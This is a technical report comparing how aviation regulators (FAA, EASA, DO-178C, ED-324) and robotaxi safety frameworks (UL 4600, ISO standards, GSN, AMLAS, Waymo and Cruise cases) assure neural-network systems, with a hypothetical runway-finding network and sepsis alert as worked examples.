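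Regulators therefore accept evidence about how the company developed the software. An ordinary program can be free of dangerous mistakes, and if it is, it will never fail dangerously, however few hours it has flown. Precise requirements, independent checks and thorough tests all make such mistakes less likely.

Nobody has established how much meeting DO-178C's objectives reduces the chance of failure. There is no proof that software which meets all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours, or that level A software fails a hundred times less often than level B software. DO-178C itself warns against treating a software level as a failure rate. Adler and Klaes made the same criticism of industrial standards. Software that departs from its requirements rarely causes airliner crashes, which is some evidence that the standard works. But pilots, spare systems and cautious design also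 prevent crashes, so the record cannot show how much DO-178C contributes.

The argument from careful development is even weaker for the runway finder. An ordinary program may contain no dangerous mistakes, but developers expect a network trained to interpret pictures to get some of them wrong. The company therefore has to know how often and how badly the network errs, which it cannot learn from records of careful work.

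### Where a neural network breaks DO-178C

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains why traceability is a problem for neural networks. Designers normally derive each low-level requirement from the one above it and can give their reasons. When they train a network, it replaces the low-level requirements. The network consists of thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or millions in a large vision network. One of the runway finder's weights might be 0.0371, and no one can say which requirement that number serves or what would happen if it were 0.0372.

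This also undermines the hazard analysis. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace how each failure would affect the aircraft. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour, so they could not list it.

Structural coverage fails for a different reason. The code that runs a network is short and repetitive. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer to the next layer. Every picture goes through nearly all of this code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), point out that one test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. The same code could run a network that finds runways and another that finds swimming pools, since only the weights differ, and both would pass the coverage test.

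Much of DO-178C still applies. The program that loads each image, runs the network's calculations and sends the result to the autopilot is ordinary software, and the FAA proposes to handle it in the traditional way once the company has validated the network as a mathematical function. The company must also check that the network still works after moving from the powerful computers used for training to the smaller one on the aircraft, which may round numbers differently. Independent reviewers can still examine the images, labels and tests, though they would learn almost nothing from reading the network's weights.

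### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's solution is to examine how the network learned. It calls this learning assurance in its concept papers, which set out what it expects of companies until formal rules are ready. The company must take planned, systematic steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, and show that the network performs well enough, including on inputs it was not trained on. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the objectives in some detail. For the runway finder, they would mean roughly the following.

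The company first defines the kinds of runway, weather, light and approach angle the system must handle. It then shows that its pictures cover those conditions and are labeled correctly. If it wants the system to work in snow, it needs enough pictures of snow. It also documents the training so that an auditor can trace any version of the network back to the pictures and settings that produced it, although the auditor still cannot trace a weight to a requirement.

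Next, the company tests the network on separate pictures and calculates a limit on how much worse it could perform in service. The simplest such limit is the 3/*n* bound, which applies when the network made no errors in its tests. The company also tests the network with small disturbances, such as camera noise or rain on the lens, and confirms that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. Engineers need enough explanation to investigate faults, pilots need enough to know when to rely on the system, and the aircraft must record data for accident investigators.

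Engineers draw this as a W, in which the ordinary V-model gains another V for data, training and the testing of the network.

Learning assurance consists partly of more process evidence and, unlike DO-178C, is not supported by decades of safe flying. But it also requires the company to measure how the finished network performs, which DO-178C never required for ordinary software.

EASA seems well aware of the limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and none at level A or B. Landing in fog with no other safeguard is a level A function, so EASA would reject that version of the runway finder. A version that only advises pilots in clear weather would have a better chance. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to give its first approvals of machine learning by the end of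 that year, under special conditions written for individual projects.

Formal rules are following slowly. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which leaves aircraft to aviation law but requires that law to reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to separate areas of aviation. The trade site Unmanned Airspace gave 2026 as its date, but it had not been published when Ryan wrote.

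EASA's guidance sorts AI into levels by the role left to people. At Level 1 the system assists them, at Level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. The third edition of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, is the first to cover Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on 12 August. EASA is therefore exploring aircraft that fly with nobody in charge on board while its rules for systems that advise a pilot are still unfinished.

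### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA handles machine learning one project at a time. A company that wants to use a neural network agrees with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations, and the two record this in an "issue paper". The FAA hopes to write general guidance once it has enough issue papers.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of its training data, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance.

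This was a sensible place to begin, but it leaves most of the runway finder's problems unsolved. A poor altitude recommendation wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, so the function is only level D. At that level, DO-178C has no coverage objective and does not require links from code to low-level requirements, so the objectives that a network cannot meet mostly do not apply. Collins also had an existing algorithm to compare the network with. The runway finder's developers have no algorithm that can locate the runway in an arbitrary photograph, so they need either people to label the pictures or precise position records.

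For higher levels, the FAA is studying the Overarching Properties, a scheme it developed with NASA and industry. The company would argue that it has defined the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves that way (correctness), and that anything else the system does is harmless (innocuity). This is close to a safety case. Tan notes that the report presenting the properties is not official guidance. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest part for AI. The runway finder's developers, for instance, would have to show that the network does not mistake a straight stretch of motorway for a runway, and also identify everything else it might mistake for one.

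Designers could also surround the network with simpler systems. A conventional program could compare the network's position estimate with the aircraft's satellite position and order the pilots to climb away if the two differ by more than 20 metres. The FAA asks why, if such a backup can guarantee safety, it shouldn't be used all the time. For the runway finder, a reasonable answer is that a check can be much less precise than the system it checks. A satellite position may be accurate enough to catch a 40-metre error but not to land by.

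ARP4754B can allow a lower development assurance level for one part of a system if an independent part, developed to a high level, protects against its failure. Regulators have been cautious about extending this to AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level merely because a network is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not lower it for Collins either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which assessed this kind of runtime check among other methods, still recommended new standards specific to AI.

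The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It treats learning AI as a research topic. A company may record pictures in service and retrain a fixed network on them, but it must assure each new version before use. Even so, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems (2026)* finds that practical guidance for the period after approval remains vague and leaves much to developers and operators.

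In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to draft policy documents by the end of that year and papers on particular uses of AI by early 2026, but set no date for the advisory circulars that would give companies a standard route to approval. It is unclear how closely the FAA has kept to this schedule, and the agency has apparently not issued a second version of the roadmap. The roadmap's first principle is to use existing aviation methods where they are adequate, but the FAA concedes in *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine learning expertise, that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

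### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Airlines fly the same aircraft in the United States and Europe, so manufacturers want one machine learning standard that both regulators accept, as they accept DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

The standard will add a layer between ARP4754B and DO-178C. Its central unit is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the programs that prepare their inputs and process their outputs. For the runway finder, this would include the program that crops and brightens each picture, since a fault there could make a sound network give wrong results. The company would still do the usual hazard assessment first and use DO-178C for the software that runs the network.

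The first edition of *ARP6983 / ED-324* will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, according to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Companies cannot use it above level C, and it leaves out information security and human factors. The committee attributes the level C limit to caution about a new technology. A limit based on statistics would be much the same, because a manufacturer can realistically collect the 150,000 clean landings needed when a failure would be classed as major, but would take a decade to collect the 15 million needed for a more severe class.

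The committee writes in the slides that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect, but also that safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting errors. These claims are consistent only if "correct" means "wrong no more often than the threshold allows". That definition is reasonable, but it differs greatly from DO-178C, under which developers fix or justify known errors.

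Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, which thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants companies to set requirements for measurable properties, including the network's precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its answers, and how much those answers change when the input changes slightly. It also wants to know what the network does outside its operating conditions, for example when the camera points at a motorway.

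The FAA is right to press this point, because little is known about how process relates to failure rates. Measurement is also limited, because the 3/*n* bound applies to any property the company tests by sampling. Neither careful process nor measurement is yet enough for level A, and the draft doesn't describe a way to reach that level.

The standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting reports should follow in June 2027. After the standard is published, each regulator must still decide whether to recognise it.

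### The same steps under the AI RMF

A company could also take the runway finder through the AI RMF. Most of aviation's steps have a counterpart there.

| Step | Civil aviation | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how bad a failure would be | Five classes, with methods in ARP4761A | The company documents the likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1) |
| Set the acceptable risk | The regulator's guidance gives a rate for each class | The company sets its own tolerance (Map 1.5) |
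| Decide how careful to be | Levels A to E fix the objectives | The company matches its effort to its own tolerance (Govern 1.3) |
| Handle requirements | Developers trace each one to code and tests | The people involved collect and understand them (Map 1.6) |
| Test the system | Structural coverage for ordinary code; generalisation and robustness for networks | The company demonstrates validity and safety (Measure 2.5 and 2.6) |
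| Check the work | Separate reviewers for set objectives, then the regulator | Internal experts or outside assessors (Measure 1.3) |
| Decide whether to go ahead | The regulator grants or refuses approval | The company decides (Manage 1.1) |
| Change the system later | The company assures each new version before use | The company has plans for monitoring and for managing change (Manage 4.1) |

In most rows the company does similar work under both approaches, but they differ in who sets the amount required. Suppose the company runs the network through 1,000 clean landings, which supports a failure rate of no more than about 3 in 1,000 landings. If its own tolerance is 1 in 100, it can cite Measure 2.6 and put the system into service in fog. Under aviation's rules, the same evidence would fall short by a factor of more than a million.

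The AI RMF is easier to apply to neural networks than DO-178C, but only because it requires less. It does not require developers to trace requirements to lines of code, so a network's weights cause no difficulty. Aviation standards specified what engineers had to show, so engineers found out exactly what they could not show about a network. A company that used only the AI RMF could miss the problem, although Measure 1.1 calls for documenting any risk that cannot be measured.

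The AI RMF covers some harms that the FAA leaves out. The FAA excludes ethics from its roadmap and considers bias only where it affects safety, as when a system that monitors pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than for others. EASA does include ethics, partly because of the AI Act. This difference matters little in practice for the runway finder. If the company collected its pictures in Europe and the network does worse at African airports, an AI RMF reviewer might call the problem bias and an aviation engineer would call it incomplete data, but both would ask the company to take more pictures.

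The FAA's roadmap mentions the AI RMF as a development outside aviation that the industry should follow. The FAA promises to use such standards as far as they fit into aviation's existing system, and wants to adapt AI to aviation rather than the reverse. The company could use the AI RMF to organise its staff, record harms that aviation rules do not cover, and manage AI tools used only on the ground. It would still need the regulator's approval before the runway finder could land an airliner.

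## Safety cases for self-driving vehicles

EASA does not yet accept neural networks in any function whose failure could bring down an airliner, but robotaxis already rely on them to detect people, with no driver to notice if they miss someone. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The car industry had no standard like DO-178C that these networks could meet, so developers have used safety cases to argue that the networks are safe, and regulators are starting to require such cases.

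### UL 4600

UL, an American safety standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The voluntary standard mainly requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle, its maintenance, its remote support staff and the people it will meet on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the standard as explicitly non-prescriptive about how a company designs the vehicle. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out that it also has no pass/fail criteria for safety.

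Much of UL 4600 consists of lists of "prompt elements", which are things the safety case has to address. Some are mandatory, but a company can leave out others if it gives a reason. The lists exist because engineers overlook things. A team that has tested its cameras in rain and fog may never have thought about steam from a manhole or a child in a Halloween costume.

The prompts also specify some of the evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft standard, in which a company that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably must support the claim with at least the rate at which the vehicle misses real objects and the rate at which it detects objects that do not exist. Both kinds of error can cause crashes, since a vehicle can hit a person it fails to detect or be hit from behind when it brakes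 for an object that isn't there.

An independent assessor then reviews the case for gaps in its reasoning and evidence, but has no power to keep the vehicle off the road. The assessor may work for the same company, but not on the team that built the vehicle or wrote the argument.

UL 4600's definition of "safe" is circular. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes it as having an acceptable risk after mitigation "as defined by the safety case". The company that writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means, much as it sets its own risk tolerance under the AI RMF. UL 4600 makes this harder to abuse by requiring the company to defend its definition to the assessor.

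The standard also highly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle. Suppose a company finds 200 hazards and accepts each one because it is expected to kill someone only once in a billion miles. Together, the hazards would kill someone every five million miles, compared with roughly every 80 million miles for American drivers.

### How the ISO standards fit in

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover narrower questions, and a company can use work done under them as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. The table sorts some possible causes of one hazard, a robotaxi that fails to brake for a pedestrian.

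| Cause | Most relevant standard |
|---|---|
| The camera loses power | ISO 26262 |
| The camera works, but low sun hides the pedestrian | ISO 21448 |
| The training pictures included too few people in wheelchairs | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Depot staff leave a film of soap on the lens | UL 4600 |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver could control it. Together, these ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A robotaxi has no driver to take control, so many of its functions need a level closer to D.

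Under ISO 21448, engineers search for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, in which a vehicle with no fault behaves dangerously. They try to fix the known ones and to find others before the public encounters them. The 2019 version mainly addressed driver assistance and, according to Adler and Klaes, included a warning that higher levels of automation might need further measures. The full standard, published in 2022, also covers those levels.

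ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements for a neural network, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that the network is safe enough for its job. ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard.

Adler and Klaes explain why a company needs an explicit safety argument even if it follows the ISO standards closely. An auditor can check every document that ISO 26262 calls for, but the standard leaves implicit why those documents show that the car is safe. That was acceptable when safety functions were simple, but it works less well for a vehicle that has to predict what a cyclist will do.

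### Drawing an argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each kind of statement has its own shape. Solid arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows link a claim to its context and assumptions. In GSN, claims are "goals" and pieces of evidence are "solutions".

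Here is a small argument about a robotaxi at pedestrian crossings, with invented figures.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The taxi stops for pedestrians at marked crossings |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Mapped city streets, up to 30 mph, day or night, no snow |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about seeing the pedestrian and stopping the taxi |
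| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The taxi detects anyone on the crossing from at least 50 metres away |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle | Once it has detected someone, the taxi stops within 25 metres |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Nothing hides the pedestrian from the taxi |
| Solution for Goal 2 | Circle | Results on labelled video of 10,000 crossings |
| Solution for Goal 3 | Circle | Braking tests on wet roads |

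Goal 3 is plausible. At 30 mph, the taxi covers about 7 metres if it takes half a second to react, then about 15 more under firm braking. Goal 2 gives it 50 metres, which leaves about 28 to spare.

The assumption is the weak part. A van parked beside the crossing could hide a child until the taxi is 10 metres away, when it can no longer stop. Better cameras wouldn't help. The company needs another goal with its own evidence, perhaps that the taxi slows to 10 mph whenever it cannot see the whole crossing. Someone reading the results for Goal 2 and Goal 3 in two separate test reports might easily have missed this problem, since both sets of tests went well.

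GSN only makes an argument easier to inspect. A company can still draw a neat diagram of a bad argument. Real diagrams may also have hundreds of boxes, and few people will read them as carefully as they can read this small one.

### AMLAS and the neural network

Goal 2 depends on a neural network, and video results give it little support without an account of how the network was developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a process for building this part of a safety case and provides reusable argument patterns. Like GSN, AMLAS comes from York. Developers carry out its six stages alongside the ordinary work of building the network.

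1. Scoping. The team works out what the vehicle needs from the network. If the taxi must stop at crossings, the network might have to identify anyone on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. Requirements. The team turns this into requirements that it can test on a network. One of the guidance's own examples is that the network detects any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Others are that it keeps performing across a defined range of lighting, and that it recognises people whatever their pose.
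3. Data. The team specifies what the data must contain and keeps some aside for verification. For the pose requirement, it needs pictures of people crouching, lying down and pushing prams.
4. Learning. The developers train the network, test it themselves and justify their choice of model.
5. Verification. People with some independence from the developers test the network on data that the developers have not used.
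6. Deployment. The team installs the network in the vehicle, checks that it still meets its requirements there, and plans for wrong outputs and unsuitable inputs.

Each stage produces both evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole process to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that a team must produce. That system ran in a simulator under very restricted conditions, so a vehicle on public roads would probably require more work.

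An accuracy of 0.93 applies to single pictures, so the network could miss a pedestrian in about one picture in 14. A taxi that takes ten pictures a second gets about 20 of them between first seeing the pedestrian at 50 metres and having to brake. If misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all 20 would be 0.07^20, which is effectively zero. But misses tend to come in runs, as with the runway finder in low sun, so the team also needs a requirement about consecutive pictures, for example that the network never loses a pedestrian for more than half a second.

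*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service. AMLAS also works best when the network has a narrow task. Some developers now use a single "end-to-end" network for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. No one can specify how accurately such a network must detect pedestrians, because it may never produce a list of pedestrians to check. Japan raised this problem with the United Nations group on automated driving in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online record of vehicle rule-making. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider amending its rules.

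### Safety performance indicators and the AI RMF's monitoring

A safety case written before launch contains predictions, and some will be wrong. UL 4600 deals with this through safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to fix the vehicle or the argument.

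Suppose the company claims under Goal 2 that the taxi detects all but one in 10,000 pedestrians from at least 50 metres. In its first month the fleet passes 500,000 pedestrians, so the company expects no more than about 50 late detections, but it finds 90. Nobody has been hurt and the crash statistics look perfect, but the company now knows that part of its safety case is wrong. However, a taxi does not record the people it never detected, so the company would have to find them some other way, for instance by having staff review a sample of the video.

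Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, while near misses and late detections are leading ones. Leading indicators are useful only if they precede crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of this, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It assessed how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time left before a collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but the drivers were human. A robotaxi might safely follow other cars more closely because it reacts faster, or it might keep its distance and still crash for reasons that wouldn't affect a human driver.

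Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, find a related weakness in UL 4600 and the literature, which give many examples of SPIs but often don't explain how each one is supposed to make the vehicle safer. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, propose justifying the SPIs in the safety case as well, and monitoring them with "meta-SPIs", such as a count of near misses that no SPI predicted.

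Under Measure 2.4 of the AI RMF, a company also monitors its system in production, and the Playbook suggests comparing the results with those from testing. The company might learn that its network's detection rate had fallen from 97% to 95%. It would then have to decide whether the drop mattered, probably under pressure to keep its taxis running. With a safety performance indicator (SPI), the company has decided beforehand how large a drop matters, and the safety case also shows which other claims depended on the one that failed.

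The AI RMF's monitoring is broader than tracking safety performance indicators (SPIs) because it includes feedback from users and affected communities. That feedback could reveal problems that no claim in the safety case covers, such as robotaxis stopping where blind passengers cannot find them. A company could use the feedback to find missing claims, and use SPIs to monitor existing ones.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

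The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that its vehicles present no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 paper by Waymo staff, describes how the company supports that claim. Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, from how the vehicle drives, and from how the company runs the service. It tests every new release against acceptance criteria in all three areas, and the safety case explains why passing those criteria is enough to support the claim.

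Waymo judges collision avoidance partly against a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the danger, a higher standard than the average driver. In an earlier study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021. The framework's main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient when everything works, it fails safely when something breaks, it keeps improving, it is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

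Waymo and Aurora deserve some credit for publishing this much, but neither has published a full safety case. Outsiders can see what sort of evidence Waymo collects and the outline of Aurora's argument, but not most of the thresholds or results. The companies have some reason to keep these confidential, since they would help competitors. As a result, only insiders and people the companies invite can do the checking that a safety case is meant to allow.

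### Crash rates

Waymo is much more open about crashes. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Waymo uses these reports to compare its vehicles with human drivers, and lets anyone download the data. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026.

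| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages, so they may be off by one or two. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

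The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its own taxis drive most. This matters because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in its San Francisco comparison as in its Phoenix one. Waymo also raises the human injury figures because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

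Waymo's staff did most of this research, but other evidence supports its findings. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a similar result from Waymo's first large comparison, which found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. These results make it hard to doubt that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them.

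Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of the total. The figures do not show which vehicle was in front.

Waymo says it uses the safety case to decide, before each release, whether its taxis are safe enough, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked. This seems right, because the crash data pool miles from all of Waymo's software versions, and a new version has no record of its own. To show that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a company would need to drive it about 14 million miles without one, by the same 3/*n* bound that applied to aircraft. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could do this in weeks, but a start-up with 20 cars would need more than a decade.

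Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. Even if there were no deaths in 271 million miles, that would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. The data also do not cover snow, which Waymo's current cities hardly get, or freeways, which the comparison excludes.

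Some hazards do not involve a crash. Smart Cities Dive reports that some Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco when a blackout darkened traffic signals. If someone died because an ambulance could not get past, that death would not appear in the table.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. It classified the collision as an impact to its side and pulled over to get out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. As it pulled over, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

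Most of the argument for a robotaxi's safety concerns how it avoids collisions. Cruise's car may have had little chance of avoiding this one, but the dragging was a separate event. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. However, it is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it, and the car had no reliable way to tell. In GSN, the condition that nobody is under or caught on the car would be an assumption attached to a goal such as "the vehicle moves to a safe place after a collision". Anyone who wrote that assumption down would have wanted evidence for it. Cruise never published its full safety argument, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the assumption.

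Engineers had to find this hazard by reasoning about it, because crash statistics would not have exposed it. When Cruise recalled the software that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such crashes was at most 0.5.

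The day after the crash, Cruise met several agencies, including the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff already knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They played a video and expected officials to see the dragging for themselves, but connection problems may have kept some from seeing that part. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

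No test of the vehicle could have predicted this. But a safety case depends on the company's honesty, because a regulator who reads it has to rely on the company for nearly all the evidence. Aurora tries to address this by including a claim that it is trustworthy. That claim is difficult to support with evidence, though a company could at least track how soon regulators receive the complete recording of each crash. Manage 4.3 of the AI RMF calls for companies to communicate incidents to relevant people, including affected communities, but does not mention regulators.

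### Which rules require a safety case

| Rule | Does it require a safety case? | Who reviews it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, in countries that apply it | The national approval authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Only if a country adopts it into its own law | Depends on the country |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not explicitly | The government decides on authorisation |
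| US federal rules | No | Nobody |
| California's rules of April 2026 | Yes, in the form of a description | The DMV, which may consult outside experts |

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its two regulations in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to enter into force about a month later. Both require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring in service. They differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which should include the EU and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The other text is a template for countries with different legal systems, such as the United States and China.

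Under both, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Waymo's impressive crash figures would not be enough to show this, because they compare its taxis with all drivers, including careless ones. Waymo says it would like a comparison with unimpaired drivers, but nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive. The approval authority will therefore have to judge the manufacturer's argument without a benchmark figure.

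Britain uses a similar test. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says the Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles until September 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* says ministers must have particular regard to the principles when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had recommended that every applicant submit a safety case. The government could still require one in the detailed regulations, or a manufacturer may need one anyway to get technical approval under the UN rules. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) says the full system is expected in late 2027.

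American federal rules do not require a safety case. For nearly a decade NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that most of these are high-level descriptions of the product. NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "Safety Case" and "Post-Crash Behavior" among the possible chapters. Comments are open until July 2027.

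Congress may go further with the SELF DRIVE Act, which has apparently not become law. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported in February that a House panel had advanced the bill, which would override state laws on automated vehicles. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers would have to write a safety case and make it available to regulators. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in Smart Cities Dive that they would not have to submit it routinely. His objection is strong because if NHTSA asks for a safety case only after a crash, the document will help investigators, but nobody outside the company will have had a chance to spot the missing assumption beforehand.

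The California DMV's new rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, do require companies to submit "a comprehensive description of a safety case" and a description of the evidence before launch. The description must cover malfunctions, hazards that arise without a malfunction, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The company must update it before making certain changes, such as expanding the conditions in which its vehicles drive. Covington notes that the DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

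The company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can launch an ordinary robotaxi service. This is a useful minimum but weak evidence of safety. If a vehicle injured nobody in those 100,000 miles, the 3/*n* bound would show only that it has fewer than 30 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.8 in Waymo's human benchmark. A vehicle several times more dangerous than a human driver could easily pass. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case, and a description of that case may leave out the step that is wrong.

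## Risk management and approval of AI medical devices

Most makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard last revised in 2019. They never write a safety case, though California requires robotaxi companies to describe one. ISO 14971 is the safety standard most similar to the AI RMF, because it sets out a process and leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, the manufacturer must apply the process to each device, and it needs a regulator's agreement before it can sell most AI devices. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

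Suppose a company makes software that alerts hospital staff when a patient seems likely to have sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The software uses a model that analyzes each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. The figures for this device are invented.

### The steps of ISO 14971

The company starts with a risk management plan for the device, which includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It then writes down what the device is for and how people might misuse it, and identifies the hazards. ISO 14971 distinguishes between a hazard, the hazardous situation that exposes someone to it, and the harm that may follow. Here the hazard could be a missing alarm, the hazardous situation an untreated patient with sepsis, and the harm organ failure or death.

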